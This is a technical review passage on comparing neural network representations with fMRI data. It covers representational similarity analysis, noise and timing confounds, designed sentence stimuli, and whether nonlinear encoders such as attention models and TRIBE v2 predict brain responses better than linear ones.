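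A ridge penalty makes the same assumption about the weights. If the response noise has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2$, the best penalty is $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_w^2$. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte therefore regard the penalty as part of the hypothesis rather than a technical convenience. An encoder with no penalty tests only whether the responses lie within the span of the features. When a model has as many features as there are stimuli, that span includes every possible response, and in their simulations the accuracy of choosing between such models without a penalty fell to chance.

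Ordinary RSA relies on the assumption more strictly than an encoder does. With enough data, an encoder can give a voxel a large weight on a feature that hardly varies in the network, whereas ordinary RSA weights every feature by its scale in the network.

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte also simulated fMRI data from known models and counted how often each method picked the right one. RSA and ridge encoding did about equally well, both within about three percentage points of the theoretically best method for such data. But RSA did this well only when it accounted for large distances being noisier than small ones and for distances that share a stimulus having correlated errors. Simply correlating the distance matrices was about ten points less accurate in two of the three simulated experiments. The simulated responses and noise were normally distributed, as the theoretically best method requires,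 so the methods may be less accurate on real data.

### Letting features count unequally

The fixed scale is a problem because some features have much more variance in a network than others that matter as much. *Representation Biases* gives the example of a small network trained to output one easy and one hard property of its input. A matrix of distances computed from the layer just before the output mostly reflects the easy property.

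Reweighted RSA deals with this by fitting a few weights. In the example above, the layer has the right features, but the second unit contributes too much to its distances. Multiplying that unit's squared differences by 0.1 changes the distances, in the order of the table, to 1.4, 2.6, 4.4, 9, 12.6 and 17.6. They now rise in the same order as the region's, and the correlation is 1. This perfect score is weak evidence because the same six pairs guided the choice of weight, so the reweighted distances need a test on new stimuli.

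Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) did this on a larger scale in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. They used fMRI responses from 24 people to 62 pictures of faces, objects and places on a grey background, focusing on human inferior temporal cortex (IT). They compared nine convolutional networks, from 8 to 201 layers deep, each both trained and untrained. For every layer, they found the 100 dimensions along which its responses to 3,020 other photographs varied most. They computed a distance matrix for each dimension, then fitted a weighted sum of the 100 matrices, with non-negative weights, to the brain's matrix. A second fit combined the layers. They calculated all scores on pictures and people left out of the fitting.

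Fitting 100 weights per layer for the whole region is far less flexible than fitting an encoder, which has a separate set of weights for every voxel.

Storrs and colleagues needed a noise ceiling to judge the scores. Researchers can estimate one for a voxel from repeats of the same picture, but in RSA they usually compare people and report a range. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's matrix with the average matrix of everyone, including that person. This correlation is too high because the average contains some of the person's own noise. For the lower bound, they leave that person out of the average. This correlation is too low because the rest of the group gives only a noisy estimate of the true shared matrix. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a perfect model should score between the two. The gap is narrow with 24 people, since each contributes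 a twenty-fourth of the average, and wide with four.

With only the weights on whole layers fitted, untrained networks explained 12% of the explainable variance in IT. Training alone raised this to about 20%, reweighting the dimensions of the untrained networks raised it to 21%, and doing both raised it to 48%. After both, three of the nine networks were statistically indistinguishable from the lower bound of the noise ceiling, and the differences between the networks were no larger than the differences between people. Neither a network's depth nor its accuracy at recognising objects predicted how well it matched IT.

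That agrees with regression scores, where very different networks also come out alike. Fitting was the main reason the networks came out alike here, since before reweighting, eight of the 36 pairs of networks differed more than people do from one another. The same nine networks also fitted V1 well, even though its matrix is quite different from IT's. One person's IT matrix correlated at 0.38 with the group's average for IT and at only 0.16 with the average for V1. The best match for V1 lay about halfway through the networks and the best match for IT about 70% of the way, but this order appeared only after reweighting.

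A score of 48% leaves about half of the explainable variance unexplained, so failing to distinguish a network from the ceiling is weak evidence that it has nothing left to explain. The test is also small, with only 12 pictures, or 66 pairs, in each round.

### Noise and timing

Noise makes distances too large. If each measured response contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between two responses contains noise with variance $2\sigma^2$, and squaring makes the noise add to the distance on average instead of canceling. Across $P$ voxels, the expected squared distance exceeds the true one by $2P\sigma^2$, so two stimuli that evoke identical patterns will seem to differ. If every stimulus has the same amount of noise, the ranks stay the same on average, but a stimulus with fewer usable repeats will seem further from all the others.

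Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte describe the remedy of measuring each difference twice, in separate parts of the data, and multiplying the two. The woman and the dog above differ by (1, −1, 0), a squared distance of 2. Suppose the first half of the scan gives a difference of (2, −1, 1) and the second half gives (1, −2, −1). Either half alone gives a squared distance of 6. Multiplying the two differences voxel by voxel and summing the products gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The noise in the two halves is independent, so its products average to zero and the estimate equals the true distance on average. The estimate can be negative when the true distance is near zero. Researchers usually first rescale the data to remove noise that neighbouring voxels share, and call the result the crossnobis distance, which Storrs and colleagues used.

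Task timing can distort a similarity matrix more than random noise does. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) analysed a decision-making experiment with 16 conditions, some of which often followed certain others. The similarity matrix from orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, grouped the conditions in a way that matched the task's structure. When Cai and colleagues ran the same analysis on random numbers, the resulting matrix explained 84% of the variance in the one from the brain.

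The cause lies in the overlap between the responses to successive events, which researchers separate by regression. If $D$ holds the expected time course of each condition, the estimated patterns are

$$\hat\beta = \beta + (D^\top D)^{-1} D^\top \varepsilon$$

where $\beta$ are the true patterns and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. Take two conditions with time courses of equal size that overlap enough to correlate at 0.5. If the noise itself has no structure over time, the errors in their two estimated patterns correlate at −0.5, because whatever the regression wrongly credits to one condition it tends to take from the other. Two unrelated patterns then look like opposites, and more so the noisier the data. Skipping the regression doesn't help. Cai and colleagues took recordings of people at rest, pretended that the 16-condition task had been running, and compared the raw patterns. They still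 found structure, and the timing accounted for about half of its variance.

Randomizing the order of conditions reduces false structure in the similarities. Comparing patterns only between separate scanning runs also reduces it, but makes similarities look weaker than they are. Cai and colleagues instead estimate the similarities directly from the time series, without first estimating the patterns. A noise ceiling doesn't guard against false structure if everyone did the same task with the same order of conditions, because that structure is then shared across participants and raises the ceiling.

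### Stimuli that hide a difference, and stimuli that expose it

Two systems that respond to different features can also have matching matrices if those features are correlated in the chosen stimuli. Suppose a region responds to faces and a network layer responds only to skin colours. If the stimuli are portraits and photographs of grey buildings, both systems place the portraits close together and far from the buildings, and the matrices agree almost perfectly. Adding a face painted green would reveal the difference between the systems. Correcting for noise would not, because the problem comes from the choice of stimuli rather than from measurement error.

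Language has a similar problem, since sentences with different words usually also differ in meaning. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) shuffled or removed words in 627 ordinary sentences before giving them to language models. They concluded that word meanings, rather than sentence structure, account for most of the models' match with the brain. A model could therefore ignore word order and still match brain responses to such sentences.

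Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, therefore wrote sentences that could have similar words but different meanings. They made six sets of 18 sentences, with most words shared within each set. In some pairs the nouns trade places, so that a cameraman who brings equipment to a director becomes a director who brings the cameraman to the equipment. Thirty people read all 108 sentences in a 7-tesla scanner, in most cases four times. The researchers measured how similar the sentences were to one another in the brain's language regions and compared the results with those from several kinds of model. One model averages the meanings of the words and ignores their order. Another labels who did what to whom before comparing sentences. The "transformer" score is the average for five neural language models.

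| Model | All 5,778 pairs | The 918 pairs within sets |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word meanings | positive | −0.204 |
| Language models (transformers) | positive, 0.001 from the word average | −0.045 |
| Model with labelled roles | positive, 0.009 from the transformers | 0.070 |

Over all pairs, the models would have been hard to tell apart. Within sets, the word average had a clearly negative correlation, because its representations of sentences with swapped nouns are nearly identical while the brain's responses to them differ. The transformers were in between. Fodor and colleagues had preregistered this order, so they are unlikely to have found it by trying many analyses.

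The preprint *When word order matters* averaged each sentence's responses over all its presentations before comparing them, so noise and timing could affect the similarities. A different random order for each person should, however, keep timing from creating the same pattern in everyone. The preprint reports its main results without a noise ceiling, so it is hard to say whether 0.07 is small or close to the best possible. Long sentences evoked similar patterns in most regions regardless of meaning, and the researchers had to remove this effect statistically. Reviewers noted that the match with the structured models was clearest in visual cortex and shrank elsewhere after a control for visual similarity. They also pointed out that the measure of similarity differs between models. One set of sentence graphs matched the brain well under one measure and poorly under another.

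Several hundred volunteers rated how similar the sentences were in meaning, and their ratings agreed closely. Within sets, the ratings correlated at 0.68 with the model with labelled roles and at 0.66 with the transformers, but at about zero with the similarities between brain responses. If those brain similarities don't reflect what people judge to be similar in meaning, a model's failure to match them is weak evidence about how that model represents meaning. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differed too much, because the raters compared sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read them one at a time.

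The designed sentences separated models that ordinary sentences would have left tied, and the word average looks like a poor account of the brain. The claim that transformers fail to represent meaning as the brain does is less secure. Fodor and colleagues themselves say that transformers encode who did what to whom. RSA weights every dimension by its variance, so information that accounts for little of the variance barely affects the distances, while an encoder fitted to the same layer might still use it.

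### Checking a fitted encoder

RSA is also useful after an encoder has been fitted. A researcher can use the encoder to predict a region's response patterns to test images, then compare the distances between those patterns with the distances between the measured ones. This can reveal errors that don't show up in voxel scores. Suppose that whether a picture shows a face explains 90% of each voxel's reliable variance, and whose face or which object it shows explains the rest. An encoder that has learned only the first part correlates at 0.95 with the noiseless response of every voxel, yet it predicts the same pattern for every face. In units of a voxel's variance, the measured distance between two faces would average 0.2 per voxel, while the predicted distance would be 0.

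The correlation over the whole matrix would still be high, because a face and an object differ by about 3.8 and the encoder predicts that difference almost correctly. So the comparison has to include pairs within a category, as the word-order study needed pairs within a set. The measured distances should be cross-validated, because predictions contain no measurement noise and would otherwise seem too close together.

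Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte explain that if noise is Gaussian, independent across voxels and equal in variance, the second moment determines how well a linear decoder that can use the whole region could read out any property of the stimuli. An encoder that reproduces the second moment preserves the distinctions other parts of the brain could draw from the region, which is much of what someone would want from a stand-in.

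But the geometry can't replace the voxel scores. Swapping the predictions for two voxels would leave every distance unchanged but make both predictions wrong. A match in geometry is also weak evidence of how the encoder reaches its predictions. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a training objective that changed how their units were organised. RSA scores did not change significantly, although the altered networks relied on different parts of the input from the others and performed differently on images unlike their training data.

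## Do nonlinear mappings predict fMRI responses better than linear ones?

Nonlinear mappings sometimes predict fMRI responses better than linear ones, usually by a modest amount. With the same features and the same person's data, the best nonlinear encoders have explained 10 to 15% more of the explainable variance than ridge regression, while other nonlinear networks have scored slightly below it. Researchers have also reported two- to fourfold gains, but in those comparisons the nonlinear encoder had far more training data.

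### Kinds of nonlinear mapping

The smallest departure from a weighted sum passes the sum through a curve $g$:

$$\hat{y}_v(s) = g\Big(c_v + \sum_j w_{vj}\, f_j(s)\Big)$$

The curve $g$ might flatten at high values for a voxel whose response saturates. If $g$ always rises, it changes the size of the predictions but not their order, so the same image still gets the highest prediction.

A multilayer perceptron puts one or more layers of hidden units between the features and the voxels. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Suppose $f_1$ is 1 when a picture contains a face and 0 otherwise, and $f_2$ is 1 when it contains a body and 0 otherwise. A hidden unit that computes $\max(0, f_1 + f_2 - 1)$ responds only when the picture contains both, which no weighted sum of the two features can do.

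For films and speech, some researchers use recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one moment to the next. Others use attention, which lets the encoder weight parts of the input differently for each stimulus. Researchers can also train the whole network end to end on brain responses. The features then change along with the mapping, so there is no fixed feature space on which to compare linear and nonlinear mappings.

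Researchers have used nonlinear mappings since at least 2011, when Vu and colleagues gave each Gabor feature its own fitted curve and predicted V1 voxels about 25% more accurately than Kay and colleagues had. By 2019, as Gao and colleagues describe, researchers were fitting linear and deep mappings to the same region and treating the difference in accuracy as a measure of how nonlinear the region is.

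### Attention on the same features

Adeli and colleagues compared several mappings on the Natural Scenes Dataset, using features from the frozen vision network DINOv2. The network divides a photograph into 31 × 31 patches and describes each with 768 numbers. Ridge regression on all these features needs a weight for every number in every patch, whereas the attention encoder first selects the patches that matter to a brain region.

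For each region it learns a vector $q$, called the query. For each patch $p$ of image $s$, it combines the patch's features with its position to make another vector, the key $k_p(s)$. The patch's share of the region's attention is

$$\alpha_p(s) = \frac{\exp\big(q \cdot k_p(s)/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{p'} \exp\big(q \cdot k_{p'}(s)/\sqrt{d}\big)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The encoder adds up the patches' features in these proportions, passes the result through a small network, and uses a linear readout to predict the response at each point of the region. The mapping is nonlinear because the proportions themselves depend on the image.

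Suppose a region responds to smiles, and the features record whether each patch contains a face and whether it contains an upward curve. One photograph shows a smiling person beside a blank wall, and another shows a straight-faced person beside a banana. Both contain one face and one curve, so an encoder that adds up each feature over the patches makes the same prediction for both. Giving every patch its own weights helps only if faces always appear in the same place. An attention encoder with a query that matches faces collects features mostly from the face, so the curve affects its prediction mainly for the first photograph.

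Adeli and colleagues also tested an encoder with a fixed spatial map for each region, much like the feature-weighted receptive field. These are the noise-normalised scores (squared correlation divided by the ceiling) for four participants:

| Features | Mapping | S1 | S2 | S5 | S7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Ridge | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| DINOv2 | Fixed spatial map per region | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
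| DINOv2 | Attention, one query per region | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| DINOv2 | Attention, one query per point | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 | Ridge | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50 | Attention, one query per region | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| CLIP | Ridge | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| CLIP | Attention, one query per region | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| CLIP | Attention, one query per point | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

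With one query per region, attention beat ridge by about 0.05 on DINOv2 features but by only about 0.02 on features from ResNet-50 and from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. Adeli and colleagues count about 900 million parameters for ridge on DINOv2 features, but 28 million for attention with one query per region and 50 million with one per point. Attention trained on 4,400 images also did at least as well as ridge trained on all 8,800.

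Using one query per region improved predictions mainly in the category-selective areas. Giving each point its own query then helped almost only in early visual areas, where neighbouring points respond to different small parts of the picture. The attention proportions fit this pattern. For a part of V2, they favoured the lower right of the picture regardless of content. For the occipital face area they followed faces, and for a body area they spread over whole bodies.

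Adeli and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten fits for every encoder. This usually helps networks trained from random starting weights more than it helps ridge regression, so it may account for some of the gap between them. But the gap appeared with all three feature networks, and also when the features came from captions of the pictures instead of the pictures.

### Two comparisons with little or no gain

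Matsuyama, Nishimoto and Takagi (2025), in *LaVCa*, a method for describing voxels in words, tested nonlinear mappings in a side experiment on the same four participants. Their features were a single vector of 512 numbers from CLIP for each image. They fitted ridge regression directly and trained the other mappings by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. The scores are average correlations over the 5,000 voxels that each encoder predicted best in training:

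| Mapping | S1 | S2 | S5 | S7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.501 | 0.524 | 0.570 | 0.421 |
| Linear layer, gradient descent | 0.484 | 0.512 | 0.563 | 0.405 |
| Two-layer network | 0.492 | 0.516 | 0.565 | 0.411 |
| Three-layer network | 0.491 | 0.518 | 0.563 | 0.411 |

No nonlinear network beat ridge regression for any participant. The two-layer network did beat the linear layer trained in the same way, so whether nonlinearity appears to help depends on the choice of linear baseline. All these differences are tiny. These results don't contradict the gain from attention, because with a single vector per image there are no patches to select among.

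Gao and colleagues also used CLIP features, and their linear and nonlinear networks scored nearly alike. In maps comparing their $R^2$, the two networks did not differ across most of the cortex, and the nonlinear one did slightly better in some higher areas. Gao and colleagues therefore propose examining the fitted network itself instead of comparing scores.

### How much the local mapping changes

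Any smooth mapping is approximately linear near a single image, so a small change in one feature changes the prediction in proportion. The slope acts as that feature's weight. These slopes are the same for every image in a linear encoder but vary between images in a nonlinear one, and Gao and colleagues use this variation as an index of nonlinearity.

Let $J_{ij}$ be the slope of a voxel's predicted response with respect to feature $j$ at image $i$, and $\bar{J}_j$ its average over the 1,000 test images. The distance of image $i$ from the average mapping is

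$$d_i = \sum_j \lvert J_{ij} - \bar{J}_j \rvert$$

and the index is the standard deviation of $d_i$ over the images. If there is only one feature and its slopes at four images are 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average slope is 2, the distances are 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the index is 0.87. For a linear encoder every distance is 0, and so is the index.

In all four participants, the index was lowest in V1 and highest in the face, body and place areas as a group. V2, V3 and V4 generally fell in between, although in one participant they were not clearly above V1. As one would expect, the slopes varied most for pictures of people and faces in the face and body areas, and for outdoor scenes in two of the place areas. This would fit with regions using information from an image only when their preferred category is present, as the attention results suggest.

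However, the index can be 0 even when the mapping is nonlinear. If the four slopes are −1, −1, 1 and 1, their average is 0 and each slope is a distance of 1 from it, so the index is 0 even though the slope reverses from one image to another. The index measures how unevenly the slopes depart from their average, so it misses departures that are all the same size. Departures of exactly the same size are unlikely with 768 features, but the index is still not a reliable measure of the total departure from linearity.

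The index also grows with the size of the predictions: doubling every prediction for a voxel doubles its slopes and its index. Encoders fitted by squared error make smaller predictions for noisier voxels, so some differences between regions may reflect how predictable the regions are. Gao and colleagues rescaled the slopes to reduce this effect, and the resulting maps correlated with the original at 0.92 or more. They also point out that the index depends on the network's design and the stimuli, and that it includes nonlinearity in blood flow as well as in neural activity.

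A low index also doesn't show that a response is linear in the pixels of an image, because the index only describes how the response depends on CLIP's last layer. V1, for example, responds to pixels nonlinearly, as the contrast-energy features in the first section illustrate.

### TRIBE v2 and what its gains consist of

The largest reported gains come from encoders for films and speech. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) present TRIBE v2, a successor to the film encoder mentioned earlier, built partly to run simulated experiments. Three frozen networks process the video, the sound and the transcript. The encoder reduces each network's activations to 384 numbers for every half second and joins them. An eight-layer transformer then combines information across a 100-second window. A linear layer specific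 to each participant uses the result to predict responses at 20,484 points on the cortex, and a separate set of outputs covers 8,802 subcortical voxels.

The model was trained on 452 hours of fMRI from 25 people, who watched films, television and silent clips or listened to stories. D'Ascoli and colleagues cite totals of 720 people and more than 1,000 hours, which include four other datasets they kept for testing. In a tenth of the training steps, a shared output layer replaces the participant's own, so that the model can also predict the average response of people who were not in the training data.

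TRIBE v2 beat a linear baseline on all the training datasets. The baseline used the same features but replaced the transformer with a weighted sum over nine scans. The two- to four-fold gain comes from a different comparison, on new people with at most one hour of training data each. There, TRIBE v2 had already been trained on 452 hours and was then adjusted to each new person, while the linear encoder had only that person's data.

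Four things therefore need separating:

- **Pooling across people.** Learning from 25 people before meeting a new one would help any encoder. The linear baseline also improved when d'Ascoli and colleagues trained it on many people at once.
- **Temporal context.** The transformer could use 100 seconds of the stimulus and the linear baseline only nine scans. A linear encoder with a longer window might close part of the gap.
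- **Fusion of modalities.** Near the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, combining video, sound and text raised the score by up to 50% over the best single modality. But d'Ascoli and colleagues measured this within the transformer. A weighted sum of all three sets of features could also beat any one of them, so the gain doesn't show that the region combines them nonlinearly.
- **Fitting method.** They trained the baseline by gradient descent, which did worse than ridge regression in the experiment by Matsuyama and colleagues.

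The baseline trained on many people is the fairest comparison, since it had the same data and modalities as the transformer. TRIBE v2's advantage over it is good evidence that the transformer improves prediction, but doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from nonlinearity and how much from the longer window or the fitting method.

### New people, familiar films

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*, compared several encoders on more equal terms by giving them all the same frozen features for video, sound and text. They trained the encoders on some people and tested them on others without refitting. The three datasets covered 154 people who watched film clips, ten who watched three-second videos, and four who watched many hours of television and films.

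Without any brain data from the new person, nonlinear encoders sometimes predicted responses better than linear ones. One called MIRAGE scored within about 1% of ridge regression on the film clips and clearly better on the other two datasets. So whether a nonlinear mapping helps depends on the dataset, even when the features are identical.

People in the test group watched the same material as those in the training group in two of the three datasets, and about 90% of the same material in the third. The three-second videos included only 102 different clips, about five minutes in total. A flexible encoder could do well on these by learning the typical response to each clip, which would not help it predict responses to new clips. Zhao and colleagues accept that they have not tested generalisation to unseen stimuli.

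Linear mappings did better when the encoders could also use recent brain activity. Zhao and colleagues supplied the last eight measured scans $y_{t-1}, \dots, y_{t-8}$ along with the stimulus features $x_t$. Their linear version predicts all the regions at once as

$$\hat{y}_t = b + \sum_{\ell=1}^{8} A_\ell\, y_{t-\ell} + B x_t$$

and, when predicting several scans ahead, uses its own predictions in place of scans not yet measured. It generally beat a multilayer perceptron and a recurrent network with almost exactly as many parameters, along with two more elaborate encoders from other groups. For predictions up to four scans ahead, a version without any stimulus features did nearly as well.

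This is partly because the BOLD signal is slow, so each scan resembles the one before. Zhao and colleagues simulated neural activity in 11 regions and converted the same activity into BOLD signals that peaked after 2, 6 or 10 seconds. The slower the signal, the longer a linear model could generally predict it from its own past. The simulated activity was itself linear, so the simulation can't show whether slow blood flow hides nonlinear activity.

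Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2023), in *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models*, found the same pattern in people at rest. In scans of 700 people, they predicted the activity of 116 regions from activity at preceding time points, and linear models had the highest held-out $R^2$. One nonlinear model, which fits a separate linear model around each point in the data, came close, but it worked best when each local model covered so much of the data that the overall model was effectively linear. When they predicted one region from another, a straight line did as well as an estimate of the best possible predictor of any form.

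These results are weak evidence about mappings from stimuli to responses. The people at rest had no stimulus, and predicting the next scan is a different task from predicting the response to a picture. An encoder predicts the response to a new image without recent scans, so the setting where linear models are strongest doesn't apply.

### Why the gains are often small

One reason is that deep-network features already contain much of the nonlinearity, as Gao and colleagues argue for CLIP. When Zhao and colleagues replaced raw pixels with features from a pretrained video network, ridge regression's score on the film clips rose by 35% and TRIBE v2's by 13%. A nonlinear encoder can make up for some of what poor features lack, so better features help it less.

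Another reason is that a voxel averages over many neurons. Suppose it contains 100 neurons, and neuron $k$ fires whenever the contrast of a picture exceeds $k$%. Each neuron's response is a step from silent to fully active. But 30 neurons fire at a contrast just above 30% and 60 at just above 60%, so the voxel's response rises almost linearly with contrast. Nozari and colleagues show in simulations that averaging over neurons can hide nonlinearity, as can measurement noise, a shortage of data and averaging over time. But averaging doesn't remove a nonlinearity that the neurons share. If all 100 neurons fired only above 50%, the voxel's response would also jump at 50%.

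Noise and limited data also favour simple mappings, because every extra parameter has to be estimated from noisy responses. Suppose a voxel has a noise ceiling of 43% for three-repeat averages, and 5% of its explainable variance is beyond any linear mapping. Capturing that variance would raise $R^2$ by about 0.02. In unpenalised regression on $n$ images, each added parameter lowers held-out $R^2$ by roughly $1/n$ of the noise share of the variance, which is 57% here. With 9,000 training images, about 340 extra parameters would cancel the gain. For a voxel with a ceiling of 17%, which is typical of the dataset, about 90 would. A penalty reduces this loss but also some of the gain.

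This may explain why the successful nonlinear encoders share most of their nonlinear part across points. The attention encoder has about 28 million parameters for some 30,000 points. A linear readout from one vector of 768 numbers uses about 22 million of them, which leaves about 200 per point for the attention step, all estimated jointly. TRIBE v2 also shares its transformer among 25 people.

In decoding, *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) reports that linear mappings from brain activity to a network's features consistently beat shallow nonlinear ones at picking out the right stimulus. It similarly suggests that, with the amounts of data typical of fMRI, the extra flexibility of nonlinear mappings distorts useful directions and amplifies noise.

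### A code that a linear mapping misses

A linear mapping can still fail completely when the features are few and chosen by hand. Several groups had looked for brain activity that rises or falls with the probability of an event and found none, although activity did follow related quantities such as surprise. *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain* (Foucault, Bounmy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether voxels instead respond to particular ranges of probability.

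Foucault and colleagues scanned 26 people at 7 tesla in four sessions each. In every session, participants watched a sequence of 420 stimuli, each either A or B. A hidden probability determined how often A appeared, and it changed abruptly at unpredictable times. Participants silently tracked this probability and reported their estimate only about once every 22 stimuli, so that planning a report would not affect most of the scans. Their reports correlated at 0.79 with the estimates of an ideal observer, a model that makes the best possible use of the sequence. For the trials without reports, the researchers used the ideal observer's estimates.

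They then compared two encoders for every voxel. The linear one predicts a response proportional to the estimated probability $x$. The other adds up bell-shaped curves centred on different probabilities $\mu_k$:

$$\hat{y}_v(x) = c_v + \sum_k w_{vk} \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With suitable weights, a sum of bell-shaped curves can approximate any smooth curve. Suppose a voxel responds with 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 to probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The probability completely determines the response, but the best straight line through these points is flat and explains none of the variation in the response. A weighted sum of bell-shaped curves fits the points well.

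A voxel like this one might be responding to unpredictability, which is also greatest at 0.5. Foucault and colleagues therefore controlled for unpredictability and surprise in every fit. They scored the encoders on a session left out of the fitting, and compared each score with scores for sequences that the person had not seen. In simulations of the whole experiment, the linear encoder detected only linear codes, while the flexible one detected both linear and nonlinear codes and did not confuse probability with confidence.

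The flexible encoder revealed a code for probability in the dorsolateral prefrontal and intraparietal cortex. Responses were highly non-monotonic, and different voxels preferred different ranges of probability. In the same scans, responses to people's confidence in their estimates mostly rose or fell steadily, so it is unlikely that the method produces non-monotonic curves regardless of the data. The analysis assumes that people's silent estimates followed the ideal observer's. Their reports support this for probability but much less for confidence, where the correlation was only 0.16.

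The flexible encoder is still a linear mapping whose features are the bell-shaped curves. A large network layer may contain units that respond to different ranges of a quantity, and ridge regression on that layer could then find a code like this one without a nonlinear mapping. The failure is more likely when a researcher describes each stimulus with a single number.

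## What does a nonlinear mapping cost in interpretation?

A nonlinear mapping can find information in a network layer that a weighted sum misses, but it can also perform a computation that the layer never did. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the held-out score, so a high score is weaker evidence about the layer when the mapping is nonlinear.

Suppose a region responds only to pictures that contain both a face and a body. A network layer has one unit for faces, $f_1$, and one for bodies, $f_2$, each either 0 or 1. The four combinations are equally common and there is no noise. The best weighted sum is $\hat{y} = -\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 f_1 + \tfrac12 f_2$:

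| Face | Body | Response | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Every prediction is wrong by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of the response is 3/16, which gives an $R^2$ of 2/3. The hidden unit from the previous section, $\max(0, f_1 + f_2 - 1)$, has an $R^2$ of 1.

Now suppose the region responds when exactly one of the two features is present. The best weighted sum predicts 0.5 for every picture and scores 0, while a small network that computes $f_1 + f_2 - 2\max(0, f_1 + f_2 - 1)$ scores 1. The mapping itself combines the features, just as a classifier that finds faces in retinal activity does the detecting itself, so the score of 1 is no evidence that the layer combines them.

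This also hides differences between layers. If a later layer has a unit for faces that appear with bodies, a linear mapping gives the later layer a score of 1 and the earlier one 2/3, so the researcher learns where the combination becomes explicit. A nonlinear mapping gives both layers a score of 1.

The fitted encoder is also harder to interpret. In the linear encoder, adding a face to any picture raises the prediction by 0.5. In the network that predicts the "exactly one" region, adding a face raises the prediction by 1 if there is no body and lowers it by 1 if there is one. The average effect is 0, even though adding a face changes the prediction in both cases. *LinBridge* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) extracts the part of a nonlinear encoder's slopes that stays the same across pictures. In its data, the $R^2$ values from this shared part alone correlated with those of the full encoder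 at 0.997 across voxels, but for the "exactly one" region the shared part would be zero.

A small gain in accuracy doesn't show that the nonlinearity is unimportant. In everyday photographs, faces usually come with bodies. If 45% of the pictures have both, 45% have neither, 5% have only a face and 5% only a body, the weighted sum explains 91% of the variance in the region that responds only when both are present. The nonlinear mapping would add only 9 percentage points, so a researcher might reasonably choose the linear one, even though the region's rule is the same as before.

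### Linear mappings suit some goals better than others

Whether this loss matters depends on what the encoder is for. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) examines the three usual reasons for insisting on linear mappings: predictive accuracy, interpretability and biological plausibility. It shows that each covers several goals, few of which require linearity.

A researcher interested in predictive accuracy may only want to know whether a region's responses depend on a set of features at all. Any mapping that predicts held-out responses better than chance will do. A researcher comparing feature sets can't use just any mapping, because a powerful one could turn an early layer's features into a later layer's, as in the example above. A third goal is to build the most accurate encoder possible and run experiments on it. Ivanova and colleagues see no theoretical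 reason for a linear mapping in this case, and the features could even be raw pixels. But they say the encoder's predictions should come close to the noise ceiling, or the simulated experiments would not be trustworthy.

Someone who uses an encoder as a proxy for a brain region loses less by choosing a nonlinear mapping than someone who wants to explain the region in terms of the layer. A proxy has to match the region's responses, regardless of which part of the encoder computes them.

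Interpretability can also mean several things. The strictest aim is to read individual weights, which requires a linear mapping and features that people can name, and is unreliable even then if the features are correlated. A looser aim is to show that a layer and a region represent stimuli in the same way up to some transformation, which is usually linear but could be nonlinear if it expresses a specific hypothesis. The loosest aim is to say that a region reflects, for example, the sounds of speech. This only requires a description of the features, so any mapping will do.

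The argument that linear mappings are biologically plausible compares the mapping to a downstream neuron, which fits decoders better than encoders. Ivanova and colleagues add that real neurons probably read from few inputs and combine them nonlinearly. A linear decoder can also use signals that no neuron uses. For example, it can tell the orientation of stripes from V1 voxels partly because of large-scale biases across the map of the visual field, which are separate from the fine columns of cells that process orientation. Sometimes plausibility calls for a nonlinear mapping, because blood flow responds nonlinearly to neural activity and an encoder that ignores this could favour features that happen to resemble the blood-flow response.

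Ivanova and colleagues propose measuring how complex a mapping is instead of sorting mappings into linear and nonlinear. One measure is description length, the number of bits needed to specify the mapping. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features and a voxel responds to the product of two of them. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying the right one takes about 19 bits. With 10 bits for its weight, the whole mapping takes about 29 bits. A linear mapping with a weight for every feature takes 10,000 bits at the same precision, so the nonlinear mapping is far simpler by this measure.

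They discuss three measures of a mapping's complexity. The number of parameters is easy to count, but it is the same for a linear mapping that uses five features and one that uses all 1,000. Description length captures that difference, but researchers must first agree on a way of encoding mappings. The number of training images a mapping needs to reach a given accuracy is practical to measure, but it doesn't necessarily reflect how many different functions the mapping could represent.

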